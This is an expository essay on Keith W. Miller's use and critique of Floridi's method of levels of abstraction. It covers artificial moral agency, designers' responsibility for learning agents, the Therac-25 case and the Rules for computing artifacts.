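# Keith W. Miller's Use of Floridi's Method of Levels of Abstraction

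## Floridi's method and his case for artificial moral agents

The method of levels of abstraction is a way to state explicitly which features of a thing an observer considers when describing it. It comes from computer science, where programmers routinely describe the same system in more or less detail. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, and J. W. Sanders, a computer scientist, both then at Oxford, applied it to ethics in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They used it to argue that some software is a moral agent, an entity whose actions can count as morally good or evil.

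Keith W. Miller is a computer scientist who writes about ethics from the software developer's perspective. He began in software testing. According to University of Illinois Springfield's *Professor Keith Miller studies computer ethics and robots* (2010), he repeatedly faced the question "How good is good enough?" when calculating how likely a program was to crash. He first engaged with Floridi and Sanders's work in *Angels and artifacts* (Miller and Larson, 2005) and continued in papers with Frances Grodzinsky and Marty Wolf and, separately, with Deborah Johnson.

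The angels in the 2005 title come from Thomas Aquinas, who discussed whether they could be moral agents. Miller and Larson describe the difficulty as a suspicion that angels lacked enough independence from God to make genuine moral choices. A developer might find the comparison apt because a program also has a maker, and one can ask how far its choices are its own.

### How the method works

The basic unit of Floridi's method is the observable, which *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2008) defines as a typed variable together with a statement of which feature of the system it stands for. A typed variable is a name and the set of values it may take, and the system is whatever is under study. Suppose Peter, in Oxford, introduces a variable h whose values are rational numbers and says it stands for a person's height in feet. Ann, in Rome, introduces the same typed variable but says it stands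 for height in meters. Their observables are different because they will record different numbers for the same person.

A level of abstraction (LoA) is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Wine is Floridi's everyday example. Two people dealing with the same bottle might work with these sets:

- **Tasting level:** bouquet, color, clarity, sweetness, acidity, tannin.
- **Purchasing level:** maker, region, vintage, supplier, quantity, price.

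Neither person is wrong about the bottle. But price is not an observable at the tasting level, so nobody can say at that level whether the bottle is overpriced. Similarly, nobody can judge at the purchasing level whether the wine is too acidic.

Some combinations of values never occur. For instance, a wine can't be both white and highly tannic, although a list of observables alone would allow it. So Floridi adds a predicate to a level, a condition that is true of exactly the combinations the system can have. He calls this predicate the system's behavior at that level.

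To move between levels, an observer has to say how the observables of one relate to those of another. Floridi's name for a set of levels with such relations is a gradient of abstractions. The two wine levels have no observable in common, which makes their gradient "disjoint": each adds something the other leaves out. A "nested" gradient describes the same features in increasing detail. A driver needs only the color of a traffic light, with the values red, amber and green. An engineer who has to build one needs the wavelength, a positive real number. The relation between them assigns a band of wavelengths to each color, so that

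color = red if and only if λ₁ ≤ wavelength ≤ λ₂,

and likewise for amber and green. Anyone who knows the wavelength can work out the color, while the color alone leaves the exact wavelength open. The engineer's level is therefore the lower, or more concrete, of the two. Floridi also requires consistency: whatever the behavior at the higher level rules out must stay ruled out at the lower one.

A system can look undetermined because its description leaves out the observables that determine it. Floridi imagines someone watching chess who can see which file (column) each piece stands on but not which rank (row). A rook that moves along its file seems to stay put, captures seem to happen by chance, and the game looks almost random. Chess has no randomness in it, and the game looks ordinary again once the observer can also see the ranks.

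Floridi wants people to state their level of abstraction first, mainly because the choice of observables determines which questions have answers. A claim with no stated level is incomplete, just as "h is 6" is incomplete without a unit such as feet or meters. He also thinks that many disputes persist because the parties switch levels without noticing. Alan Turing's 1950 test for machine intelligence is a good example of fixing the level first. Turing chose a setting, a conversation by teleprinter, and asked how a machine would do in it, rather than defining intelligence. Floridi and Sanders (2004) say in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* that critics who want the test to cover creativity or emotion as well are objecting to the level. The method lets these critics say precisely which observables they want to add.

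Floridi insists that his position is pluralism, not relativism, because some levels of abstraction are better than others. They can be compared by how well they cohere with each other, how fully they use the available data and how well they serve the explanatory purpose. Critics, Miller among them, would dispute whether these criteria are enough to settle who counts as a moral agent.

### When software counts as an agent

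Before asking about moral agents, Floridi and Sanders ask what an agent is. Their answer treats it as a system that passes from one state to another according to transition rules, the rules that fix which states may follow which. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* gives three conditions, each relative to a level:

- **Interactivity:** the system responds to a stimulus by changing state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change state without a stimulus.
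- **Adaptability:** it can change the transition rules by which it changes state.

These are thin notions. For autonomy, an internal change that nothing outside prompted is enough. The list does not mention consciousness, understanding or desire.

Even a rock's classification depends on how it is observed. An observer who looks at it with the naked eye for ten seconds from ten meters away will see no interaction. But the rock erodes over a long period, and it absorbs the sun's radiation by day and emits it at night, so an observer who records those changes should call it interactive. Floridi and Sanders add that a pendulum appears autonomous to someone who leaves gravity and air resistance out of the description.

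The example that matters most for Miller is about machine learning, and its clearest version is Menace, a machine built from matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Donald Michie, an early researcher in artificial intelligence, described it in 1961. There are about 300 boxes, one for each position in which Menace may have to move, and the colored beads in a box represent the moves open to it there. The operator finds the box for the current position, picks a bead at random and makes that move. If Menace loses the game, the operator removes a bead for each move it made. After a draw the operator duplicates those beads, and after a win quadruples them. Good moves become more likely and bad ones less likely, until Menace stops losing.

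Whether Menace counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which it is observed. Someone who records a single game sees it respond to its opponent's moves and choose its own in a way that the board doesn't determine. At this level Menace is interactive and autonomous, but one game is too short to show any learning. Someone who records a long tournament can use ordinary statistics to show that the way Menace chooses moves is changing. At the tournament level it is therefore adaptable as well, which makes it an agent.

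If the observer can open the boxes and read the operator's instructions, they see that the operator has always followed the same rule, which is to draw a bead, make the move and adjust the beads according to the result. Only the number of beads has changed. At this level of abstraction the beads are part of the machine's state, so what looked like a change of rule was a change of state. Menace is therefore no longer adaptable at this level, and so no longer an agent.

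Floridi and Sanders make the same point about software in general. A learning program appears interactive, autonomous and adaptable when studied at a level that includes its interactions with its environment. If the observer can read the code, the program proves to be "simply following rules and hence not to be adaptive." They associate the level that includes the code with open-source software, and the level that leaves it out with commercial software, whose buyer may use the program but not inspect it. They acknowledge that the two levels are "at variance" over whether the program is an agent. Floridi later repeated the passage almost word for word in *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*.

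Their case for calling such programs agents is based on how people now use software. Any user could read the code of early programs, so it was natural to choose a level of abstraction that included the code. Most users today cannot see the code. The owner of an email filter that learns preferences sees it take in messages, sort them and gradually change how it sorts. At the owner's level, the filter meets all three conditions.

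The programmer works with the software at another level. Floridi contrasts the end user's graphic interface with the programmer's code, and Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf later named two levels after the user and the designer in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*. So the learning example supports the claim that software can be an agent, but only for an observer who does not see the code, a limit that Floridi's method makes plain.

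### From agent to moral agent

Floridi and Sanders call an action morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil, and they define a moral agent as an agent capable of such actions. They ask the reader to imagine two agents, H and W, each looking after a hospital patient. Both record the patient's condition, make decisions based on old and new information, and revise their procedures according to which treatments worked or failed. H kills the patient and W cures her. One agent is human and the other is artificial, but we cannot tell which from the observables. If the human qualifies as a moral agent on this evidence, the machine seems to qualify too, unless we add an observable that only the human satisfies.

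They also offer a way of saying when an agent is good or evil. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* treats morality as a threshold on the observables. In the fuller version, a threshold function f takes the values of all the observables at the level, x₁ to xₙ, and returns a single value. People agree beforehand on a tolerance t. The agent is morally good if

f(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ t

at all times, and evil if some action of its violates the threshold. For the email filter, f could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. For a hospital thermostat that monitors patients, f could measure the distance between their actual and their desired well-being. The account works best for software, whose observables are numerical. Floridi and Sanders doubt that anyone can fully quantify the thresholds for human beings, which mostly rest on consensus. And even for software the formula does not supply the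 tolerance. Human beings set it, using ethical judgment.

Among the four objections Floridi and Sanders answer is that a machine has no goals. They reply that programs that pursue goals are common, and that adding a goal to the list of observables would not separate H from W. Another objection is that a machine lacks intentions. They reply that nobody has reliable access to an agent's mental states, human or otherwise, and that an observer should judge by what is observable at the chosen level. To the objection that a machine is not free, they answer that an artificial agent is not deterministic and could have acted differently had it chosen differently. As in the chess example, a system may be undetermined at one level and fully determined at a lower one, and their argument requires only that the agent be undetermined at the higher level.

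They take the last objection, that a machine cannot be responsible for what it does, much more seriously. They agree that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program, but deny that this settles whether the program is a moral agent. Their argument depends on distinguishing accountability from responsibility, which people ordinarily conflate. An agent is accountable for something good or evil if it is the source of it. It is responsible if it also had the right intentional states, so that it deserves praise or blame.

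An agent can be accountable for an act, in the sense of being its source, without being morally responsible for it. A search-and-rescue dog may save a life while playing what is, to the dog, a game. We can identify the dog as the source of something morally good without supposing that it deserves moral credit. Parents correct small children as the source of a wrong long before they hold them fully responsible. Oedipus did everything he could to avoid killing his father, but killed him anyway. On this view, he is the only source of the evil but is not to blame for it. If dogs, children and tragic heroes can be accountable without being responsible, there is no obvious reason why software can't be. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* uses the term "mind-less morality" for this account of good and evil action, which leaves open whether the agent has a mind.

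The distinction is useful when a large program does harm. The teams that build such programs rely on managers' decisions, specifications written by others, off-the-shelf components and automatic code generators, so the search for one person at fault may never end. Floridi and Sanders propose that we can identify the program as the source of the harm and act on it directly, by modifying it, isolating it from the network or deleting it without a backup. Like antivirus software's repair, quarantine or deletion of an infected file, these measures are not punishment.

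They go further and call it outdated to assume that one or more individual people can always be found accountable for what software does. But they do not reject human responsibility, and they say their analysis makes it more urgent to understand it better, particularly the responsibility of those who create new artificial agents.

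## Agents controlled by a table: what the designer answers for

Floridi and Sanders wanted to better understand what obligations people have when they create artificial agents. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf ask whether an agent that changes its own programming can become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for what it does. They argue that it can't. They also argue that an agent that can't change its programming isn't a moral agent, however it appears to its users.

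They reach both conclusions with Floridi's own method, by comparing two levels of abstraction. LoA1 is the user's view of a system from outside. LoA2 is the designer's view, which includes the program. "Designer" here means everyone who designs, builds and releases the agent, whether one person or a team.

At LoA2 the designer can see a table of rules that determine what the agent does in each situation. The paper distinguishes three kinds of table by how much control the agent has over them: unmodifiable, modifiable and fully modifiable.

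### A mail filter with four rules

A small mail filter, invented here as an example, shows why the two levels differ. It has two states (relaxed and wary) and two inputs (a message from a known sender or from an unknown one), so its table has four rows.

| State | Message from | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | Known sender | Deliver | Relaxed |
| Relaxed | Unknown sender | Deliver | Wary |
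| Wary | Known sender | Deliver | Relaxed |
| Wary | Unknown sender | Junk | Wary |

Suppose the filter starts out relaxed and three strangers write in a row. The user finds the first message in the inbox and the other two in the junk folder. Then a friend writes, and the next stranger's message gets through again. At LoA1, where the user sees only messages and folders, the filter seems to have learned to distrust strangers and then to have changed its policy. At LoA2 the designer sees the same four rows throughout. Only the state has changed, as with the beads in Menace. (To meet Floridi and Sanders's condition of autonomy the filter would also have to change state unprompted, which a timer could make it do.)

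Suppose the filter can also change its table. When the user moves a message to the other folder, the filter switches the action in the row that handled it. If the user moves a stranger's message out of the junk folder, the last row changes from "junk" to "deliver," and strangers' messages get through from then on. The designer can see that the table no longer matches the one in the released product. But the designer also wrote the update rule, which the filter can't change, and knows the limits of what that rule can do to the table. With two possible actions in each of four rows, the table has 2⁴ = 16 possible versions. A careful designer could check all of them before release, including the one that sends every message to the junk folder.

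In the final case, the filter can change anything. It can add rows and states, take account of new features such as attachments or the time of day, and rewrite its update rule. The designer still knows which table the filter started with, but can no longer list the tables it might end up with. A user who sees only that strangers' messages have started to arrive can't tell whether the filter has changed its state, a row of its table or its update rule.

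The difficulty with this three-way division is that whether a table is modifiable depends on what the designer counts as the table. If the designer treats the current version of the table as part of the filter's state, the modifiable filter has 2 × 16 = 32 states. It has six inputs, which are the two kinds of message and a correction to any of the four rows. A table of 192 rows therefore describes everything the filter can ever do, and the filter cannot change that table. The same redescription works for the fully modifiable filter, though with a vastly larger table, because the processor it runs on follows a fixed set of instructions. Floridi would say that this is why people should state their level first. The point applies to LoA2 too, because "the designer's view" does not yet specify which observables it includes.

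### Why a fixed table would rule out moral agency

The argument about unmodifiable tables has a simple structure:

1. At LoA2, an observer can see that an unmodifiable table controls the agent.
2. This distinguishes the agent from a human being.
3. So the agent is not a moral agent, and its designer bears full responsibility for its behavior.

This point is clearest with Floridi and Sanders's two hospital agents, H and W. An observer can't tell them apart without adding an observable that only the human satisfies. The table is a good candidate, because an observer at LoA2 can open up the artificial agent, find the rules and see that nothing the agent does will alter them, but nobody can do this with a nurse.

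The weak point is the step from 2 to 3. Humans and machines differ in many ways that have no bearing on morality, such as what they are made of, so the argument works only if this difference is morally relevant. A natural suggestion is that it is relevant because the designer wrote every row of the table and the agent contributed nothing of its own, so the behavior belongs to the designer.

In *Information Ethics*, a set of replies to his critics, Floridi (2008) questions the suggestion that an agent stops being a moral agent once someone finds a level at which its behavior can be ascribed to its designer. If it did, he says, neuroscience might one day force us to conclude that there are no moral agents, not even humans, but only agents whose actions are "morally loaded." He adds that Turing-style tests take a known case as given, such as human moral agency, and ask whether an unknown case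 can be told apart from it, without trying to define moral agency itself.

The neuroscience comparison seems to me weaker than Floridi needs, at least as it stands.

A complete neuroscience would show what causes a person's behavior, but it wouldn't show that another person had written the rules for it. A human being would be comparable to the fixed-table agent only if someone had designed that human being.

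Philosophers of free will have imagined such people in what they call design cases, where agents seem to lack responsibility because someone designed them. In Alfred Mele's well-known version, a goddess named Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles a fertilized egg, atom by atom, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up to be thoughtful and self-controlled. When the time comes, he considers his options, judges that the act is best and does it.

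Many people feel that Ernie isn't responsible, since Diana settled the matter before his birth. One reply is that he is responsible, because he deliberates as well as anyone and how he came to exist makes no difference. Another is to look for a requirement that Ernie fails, such as having a history in which he formed his own values. The replies set requirements of different strictness, but a designed agent could be responsible under either.

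Even someone who holds Ernie responsible can deny that the four-row filter is a moral agent, because Ernie can reconsider his policies and the filter can't. On this reading, the argument about fixed tables is plausible because the agent can't revise its rules, and who designed them matters mainly for deciding who answers for the result. Floridi's doubt then has less force, though it doesn't disappear. If any learning filter can be redescribed as having a fixed table, Ernie might be too, given a sufficiently detailed description of his brain.

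### Why the designer stays responsible when the table can change

For the harder case, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf suppose an agent that has a fully modifiable table and is capable of learning\* and intentionality\*. The starred words name the machine counterparts of human learning and of intentionality, which roughly means having aims, beliefs and other states that are about something. Saying that the filter learned\* to let strangers through doesn't imply that it learned as a person does. They grant, for the sake of argument, that this agent meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency, but hold that its designer still has "strong moral responsibility."

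The wording for the modifiable table is a little weaker than for the unmodifiable table, where the designer's responsibility is "full." The designer could therefore be responsible for somewhat less as the agent gains control over its rules. But according to the argument, the designer does not stop being responsible just because the agent has become a moral agent.

Floridi accepts this conclusion and objects only to the suggestion that he would have denied it. He says he has never attributed moral responsibility to artificial agents, only accountability, by which he means being the source of a good or evil action. He also treats the learning\* agent as a clear case of an artificial agent that may qualify as a moral agent, and counts his critics as agreeing. This slightly overstates their agreement, since they say only what would follow if such an agent met his conditions.

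Floridi compares engineers to parents. If a man in his thirties turns out to be a serial killer, people may bitterly blame his parents, but the parents won't go to prison. Floridi concludes that the parents may be responsible without being accountable, and that the same will be true of engineers and the agents they design.

The analogy with parents shows that two parties can answer for one act in different ways. But its mention of prison brings in legal punishment, which involves more than being the source of an act. The analogy also plausibly understates how much designers answer for, because they often have three kinds of control that parents lack. They can choose the rules by which an agent learns, test it before release and recall it afterwards.

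None of this yet explains why designers should be responsible for behavior they couldn't foresee. Diana is easy to blame because she knew exactly what Ernie would do. The designer of a fully modifiable filter is in nearly the opposite position. According to an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, people generally can't trace what a learning system does to specific choices by its designer or to specific experiences the system had. If we normally excuse people for what they had no way of knowing, the designer seems to have an excuse.

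Miller and his co-authors later endorsed a principle that appears to grant it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, discuss The Rules, five principles for people who make and use computing artifacts. More than fifty people had signed them, including all three authors, and *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* credits Miller with starting and leading the effort. Under the first rule, the people who design, develop or deploy an artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. Under the second, responsibility is not a "zero-sum game", so one person's share doesn't shrink just because more people become involved, but a person answers only for effects they could reasonably foresee.

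How much the limit excuses the designer depends on how one describes the effect. Suppose the fully modifiable filter begins to junk whatever arrives before six in the morning, and a patient misses a hospital's notice of a new date for her operation. The designer couldn't have foreseen that a rule about early mornings would hide a letter from a hospital, but could easily have foreseen that a filter free to rewrite any of its rules might junk something important. Both descriptions are true of the same event, much as the tasting and purchasing levels both describe the same wine.

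We can't choose the broadest description, because "something may go wrong" is foreseeable for every product, and the limit would then exclude nothing. A better test is whether foreseeing the effect, under a given description, would have let the designer do something about it. In the hospital case it would have, because the designer could have prevented the filter from changing the rows for known senders, or had it show the user a daily list of what it had junked. The test therefore supports strong responsibility in that case. It wouldn't support strong responsibility for an effect that no reasonable precaution addressed, and there the 2008 conclusion and The Rules conflict unless the designer was wrong to release the agent at all.

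Sometimes that may be the right verdict. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* points out that releasing agents for whose behavior no human can fairly be held responsible would itself be a human decision. People would be choosing to trust particular learning algorithms and to do without the social practices that assign responsibility to human decision makers. A designer who says "nobody could have known what it would do" still chose to take that risk with other people's mail.

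This is a good answer to the designer who pleads ignorance, but it leaves out responsibility for the harm itself. Suppose two designers release identical filters with identical care, and one filter hides the hospital's letter, harming a patient, while the other never hides anything important. If the designers are responsible only for the decision to release, they are equally to blame. Many people will find that correct and attribute the difference to luck. Anyone who wants the first designer to answer for the harm needs a further basis for responsibility. One possible basis is the second of The Rules, which covers being answerable for an artifact's behavior and effects after deployment. A designer can owe the patient an explanation and a repair without being a worse person than the lucky colleague.

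Under the 2008 argument, designers also have responsibilities before anything goes wrong. Floridi highlights as absolutely correct its claim that they have an "increased burden of care" when their agents exhibit learning\* and intentionality\*. Demir (2012), in *Luciano Floridi’s Philosophy of Technology*, likewise takes the paper's main conclusion to be that artificial agents significantly increase a software designer's ethical responsibilities, because they make the relationship between LoA1 and LoA2 more intricate. On this view, and contrary to what the opening question suggests, an agent's autonomy increases the designer's responsibility, because designers owe more care beforehand when they can predict less. Floridi thinks this care includes restraint, and that there are perhaps some kinds of artifact nobody should build.

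In his example from September 2008, Google News picked up a little-noticed reprint of a 2002 story saying that United Airlines might go bankrupt. The reprint had no date, so the service ran it as current news. Other aggregators spread the story, it became a headline on Bloomberg, and automated trading programs began to sell. The shares fell from $12 to $3, wiping out $1.14 billion of shareholder wealth, and closed that day at $9.62, leaving the company worth about $300 million less than before.

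Floridi offers this as proof that artificial agents may do evil, but it also raises a problem about designers that is at least as interesting. His account doesn't require any of the programs to have changed its own rules. A news service that treats an undated page as new and a trading program that sells on bad news could both have run on unmodifiable tables. If so, the surprise came from the combination, and "full responsibility" for a fixed table is less straightforward than it looks in the case of the four-row filter. Each designer could know every row of one table and still not foresee what it would do when combined with the others. Floridi himself wished that the paper had included more about agents that aren't purely software, such as companies, or a driver together with a car and its GPS. These have no single designer or table.

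### A language-model agent with a memory

The 2008 paper predates today's language-model agents, so placing one among its three kinds of table extends the paper's argument. An agent's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds to a text, may stay fixed after release while the agent writes notes to a memory and reads them back later. If the table is only the weights, it is unmodifiable, and the notes are part of the agent's state, like "wary" in the mail filter. The table could also be defined as whatever determines what the agent does in a given situation, which would make it modifiable, because a note such as "archive all newsletters" has the same effect as a changed row. The second definition seems more useful, since a designer who wants to know what the agent will do next month has to consider the notes as well as the weights. Even then, the table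 isn't fully modifiable, because the agent can't rewrite the weights that determine how it responds to its notes. The agent also fits LoA2 imperfectly, because a designer who can inspect every weight still can't read off an action for each situation, as they could from the filter's four rows. But people chose to give the agent a memory, decided what it may store there and released it, so by the 2008 paper's argument they would keep at least strong responsibility for what it does with its notes.

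## Who chooses the level: Johnson and Miller's objection

The argument about tables accepts Floridi's method and adds the program to the description. The journal that published this argument in 2008 also published a more skeptical paper, *Un-making artificial moral agents*, which Miller wrote with Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of computer ethics. Johnson and Miller (2008) argue that distinguishing levels of abstraction doesn't decide whether computers are moral agents. They also think some levels are dangerous because they leave out the people who build and run a computer system, and those people may then never have to answer for what the system does.

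### What to make of computers that act on their own

Floridi and Sanders show that a learning program is autonomous at a level of abstraction that leaves out its code. Johnson and Miller reply that this doesn't make it "autonomous writ large," or autonomous without qualification. A program may look autonomous to its user even though someone else determined everything it does, much as Floridi's chess game looks random only because part of it is hidden.

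They make a similar complaint about outcomes. A program and a person can achieve the same result "by very different means," so the result doesn't show that the program acted as a person does. In the example of the hospital agents H and W, the machine might keep the same records as the human and treat patients equally well, and still not be doing what the human does.

Johnson and Miller's most radical claim is that the dispute isn't about a discoverable fact. They rely on interpretive flexibility, a concept from the sociology of technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that this means people can both interpret and design an artifact in different ways.

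In the 1960s, for example, Bob Moog and Don Buchla independently built electronic synthesizers from similar components. Moog's had a keyboard, so a pianist could play it. Buchla wanted a new source of sound and preferred pressure-sensitive touch pads, which didn't limit the player to the keyboard's twelve notes. The circuits didn't determine which of them was right about what a synthesizer should be. Moog's version won, partly because of what customers wanted.

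Johnson and Miller think the meaning of "artificial agent" is still open. They write that "there is no truth to be uncovered" about whether computers are moral agents. People are still deciding how to think of computers that behave independently. Johnson and Miller recommend descriptions that keep computers tied to the people who create and deploy them.

Johnson and Miller are open about having an agenda. They contrast "computational modelers," among whom they place Floridi, with scholars who study computers in society. They say the second group has a stake in not establishing computers as moral agents. These scholars want to show that technology is both an important part of morality and under human control.

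### The Therac-25, with and without its people

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with radiation, shows what a level of abstraction can hide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), it massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three.

Suppose an investigator records only the prescribed dose, the delivered dose and the messages on the screen. In Floridi and Sanders's terms, the threshold function could be the difference between the two doses, and the overdoses exceeded any tolerance a hospital would accept. The investigator can identify the machine as the source of the harm and recommend that the hospital repair it or switch it off. (The Therac-25 didn't learn, so it wouldn't count as an agent by their definition. A successor that adjusted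 its own dosing rules might, and the same observables would describe it.)

A colleague who also considers the people involved finds that they had tested the machine inadequately, exaggerated its reliability and failed to follow up accident reports properly. One operator testified that she had become used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she didn't notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient. Someone who looked only at the screen would conclude that the machine gave a warning, but considering the operator as well shows that the warning was nearly useless.

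The poor follow-up matters even more, because an investigator who sees only the machine cannot ask why people kept using it after the first overdose. Both descriptions are true, but a hospital that relied on the narrower one might repair the machine and leave the manufacturer's testing unchanged. This is the danger Johnson and Miller have in mind.

Including the people doesn't settle who is to blame, however. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analyzed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person, because each person's mistake might not have been fatal without the others. Computer ethicists call this the problem of "many hands." Investigators can use Johnson and Miller's recommendation to decide whom to question, but not to determine how much responsibility each person bears.

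Floridi's method supports Johnson and Miller's recommendation to a surprising extent. A level that includes only doses and messages can't be used to determine who was responsible for the overdoses, just as the taster's level can't be used to judge a wine's price. Answering the question of responsibility requires a level that includes people.

### Floridi's reply

Floridi calls Johnson and Miller's paper a caricature and denies holding most of the views they attribute to him. He says he is too much of a Kantian to think that a computational model could capture reality, and that he knows he and a dishwasher do the same job by different means. He claimed only that artificial agents are autonomous at a stated level, and he invites anyone who dislikes that level to propose a better one. He rejects appeals to freedom or intentionality because he thinks these ideas are more obscure than the autonomy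 they are meant to explain.

Johnson and Miller can answer this challenge. A description of the Therac-25 that includes its testers and operators mentions neither freedom nor intentionality, and an investigator can check everything in it. The dishwasher example doesn't settle much either, because if a machine and a person use different means, someone still has to decide whether the means belong among the observables.

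Floridi has a better case against the claim that there is no truth to uncover. In October 2007, a computerized anti-aircraft gun went out of control during a South African army exercise, killing nine soldiers and injuring eleven. The military initially suspected a software fault, but the verdict in January 2008 was a mechanical problem combined with human negligence. Floridi doubts that "interpretive flexibility" applies here. He is surely right about the cause, since redescribing the gun would not turn a mechanical fault into a software fault.

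But Johnson and Miller can accept that accidents have definite causes and still hold that moral agency is a matter of interpretation. The verdict even supports their view, because an inquiry could find negligence only by looking at people.

Floridi also attacks their remark that whether a computer's processes count as moral action is "a matter of human convention." He answers that people can't simply agree on whether raping a child counts as a moral action. If the remark covers only what computers do, the example doesn't refute it, but it points to a real weakness, which is that conventions can be wrong. Floridi gives evidence of this elsewhere in the same article, when he replies to the philosopher Philip Brey that people have often failed to see intrinsic value in other human beings, such as slaves, women and foreigners.

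The comparison with synthesizers fails here, because Moog's customers couldn't have been wrong about what a synthesizer was in the way slaveholders were wrong about the moral worth of slaves. If people can be wrong about moral agency in the same way, their agreement won't settle who has it.

Floridi's reply is also incomplete. He insists that "if artificial agents are moral agents then they are," whatever a lobby of scholars might wish, but he doesn't state a level, as his own method requires. Once he states one, he is right, because whether an email filter meets the three conditions for agency at its owner's level is a matter of fact. Johnson and Miller go too far if they deny that any test could establish it. But somebody still had to choose the owner's level, and an agenda can influence that choice.

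### Choosing a level for a purpose

In his reply to Bernd Carsten Stahl, another critic in the same journal issue, Floridi explains how people should choose a level. They can judge a level by how well it serves its goal. A child may treat his father's shoes as ships, which works for play but not for reaching America. Someone studying a building may describe its architecture, its finances or its legal status, depending on what they want to know. Several levels may work equally well, just as a hammer and a shoe can both drive a nail, so Floridi denies that there is one right level. He also denies that any level will do, since some work badly.

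This is a good answer to the charge of relativism about levels, but it leaves open who chooses the goal. Suppose a manufacturer wants to get its radiation machine back into hospitals quickly. A description that leaves out people serves that goal well, since it is enough to locate the fault and confirm the repair. The same description is useless to a patient's family who want to know who should have acted after the first overdose. Floridi's test ranks levels only once the goal is fixed, so ranking the goals themselves requires a moral argument. Johnson and Miller offer part of one when they stress how much power people have when they design computer technology and decide to adopt it.

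Floridi could accept this argument and still call some programs moral agents, because he reserves responsibility for humans and gives programs only accountability. He complains that Johnson and Miller ignore the distinction. They could answer that most people ignore it too, and that anyone who hears a program called a moral agent will probably think it is the one to blame.

Floridi worries about the opposite mistake because he thinks that describing technology as under human control creates a false sense of security. In 2007 the US Army deployed three robots armed with machine guns to Iraq. Floridi wants people to set clear criteria for such robots, investigate their safety measures and consider whether anyone should have built them.

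Both worries are reasonable, and which is more serious depends partly on how investigators, managers and customers respond to the two ways of talking. Johnson and Miller can recommend keeping computers tied to people without claiming that people control them, and their recommendation is more convincing that way. The designer of a fully modifiable mail filter can't control everything it will do but can still be accountable for releasing it.

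### Critics of the conditions for agency

Lucas (2012), in *Levels of abstraction and morality*, criticizes Floridi and Sanders's use of levels, threshold functions and state transitions to characterize artificial agents as moral agents. He also finds difficulties in their three conditions of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Part of his argument contrasts agents with patients, a patient being whatever an agent acts on. Patients also change state in response to a stimulus, which is all that interactivity requires, so Floridi and Sanders need the other two conditions to separate agents from patients. Whether a program meets those two conditions depends heavily on the level of abstraction.

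Someone who thinks that moral agency requires consciousness, intentions and free will can object to this dependence, because a program either has these things or lacks them, however an observer describes it. On this view, programs can do good and harm, and so play an important moral role, without being moral agents in the strict sense.

In reply to a related objection from Brey, Floridi argues that describing water by its chemical composition doesn't make it H₂O only subjectively. The analogy is weaker for agents, because the chemical description of water doesn't contradict the everyday one, whereas Floridi and Sanders admit that the user's level and the level that includes the code lead to opposite conclusions about whether a learning program is an agent. Johnson and Miller avoid this difficulty by denying that there is a true answer, but then they have to explain how a society could ever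 be mistaken about moral agency.

### The Rules

Miller also helped turn the concern for human responsibility into a set of principles that people could sign. These principles, the Rules, discussed earlier in connection with foreseeable harm, began at a workshop on pervasive and autonomous information technology. About forty people attended it in March 2010 (Davis, Miller and Wolkenstein 2011, *The rules*). The Rules assign responsibility without requiring a decision on whether a computing artifact is an agent.

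The first two rules cover foreseeable effects and shared responsibility. The third makes people who knowingly use an artifact responsible for that use. Makers and users act responsibly under the fourth only if they make a reasonable effort to consider the surrounding sociotechnical system, which includes laws, customs and infrastructure as well as the artifact. The fifth forbids deceiving users about the artifact, its foreseeable effects or the system around it.

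In the Therac-25 case, the fifth rule would cover the exaggerated claims about the machine's reliability. The fourth would require its makers to consider how operators react to constant cryptic messages. Under the second, the manufacturer couldn't reduce its share of responsibility by blaming the operator who ignored those messages.

Grodzinsky and colleagues discuss a case in which similar software leads to different verdicts. A distributed denial-of-service attack uses many computers to flood a website with messages until hardly anyone else can reach it. Attackers typically install the software on other people's computers without their knowledge, so the attackers are responsible under the third rule. In 2010, after financial companies cut ties with WikiLeaks, a website that had published secret US government documents, the site's supporters offered such software on Facebook. People chose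 to install it and let the organizers use their computers, so the third rule applied to them too. An observer who studied only the program and the messages it sent would miss the difference, because it lies in what the computers' owners knew and agreed to.

None of the five rules mentions levels of abstraction, and a programmer can follow them all without knowing the method. Grodzinsky and colleagues later use it to discuss The Rules from the perspectives of users (LoA1), developers (LoA2) and society at large (LoAS). They suggest, for example, that the effect of The Rules on public trust in computing professionals is best examined at LoAS. The Rules also leave open whether an artifact can be a moral agent, so Floridi could sign them without changing his position on that question.

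## Trust, cloud computing and quantum computing

The fifth of The Rules forbids deceiving users, most of whom can't check what a program does and so have to trust it or the people behind it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2011), in *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust*, ask what trust involves when at least one party is an artificial agent, and what developers must do to deserve it. In related work on cloud computing and quantum computing, the three add a level of abstraction for society as a whole, LoAS.

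### Eight kinds of trust

Their account of trust draws on the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo. Trust is a relation between a trustor and a trustee. The trustor decides to delegate something that matters to one of its goals and expects to gain by it. It also takes a risk, and the less it knows about the trustee, the greater the risk. The trustee may not know that anyone trusts it. Good results encourage the trustor to continue. Neither party has to be human in this account, since a program's "decision" can be an if–then statement.

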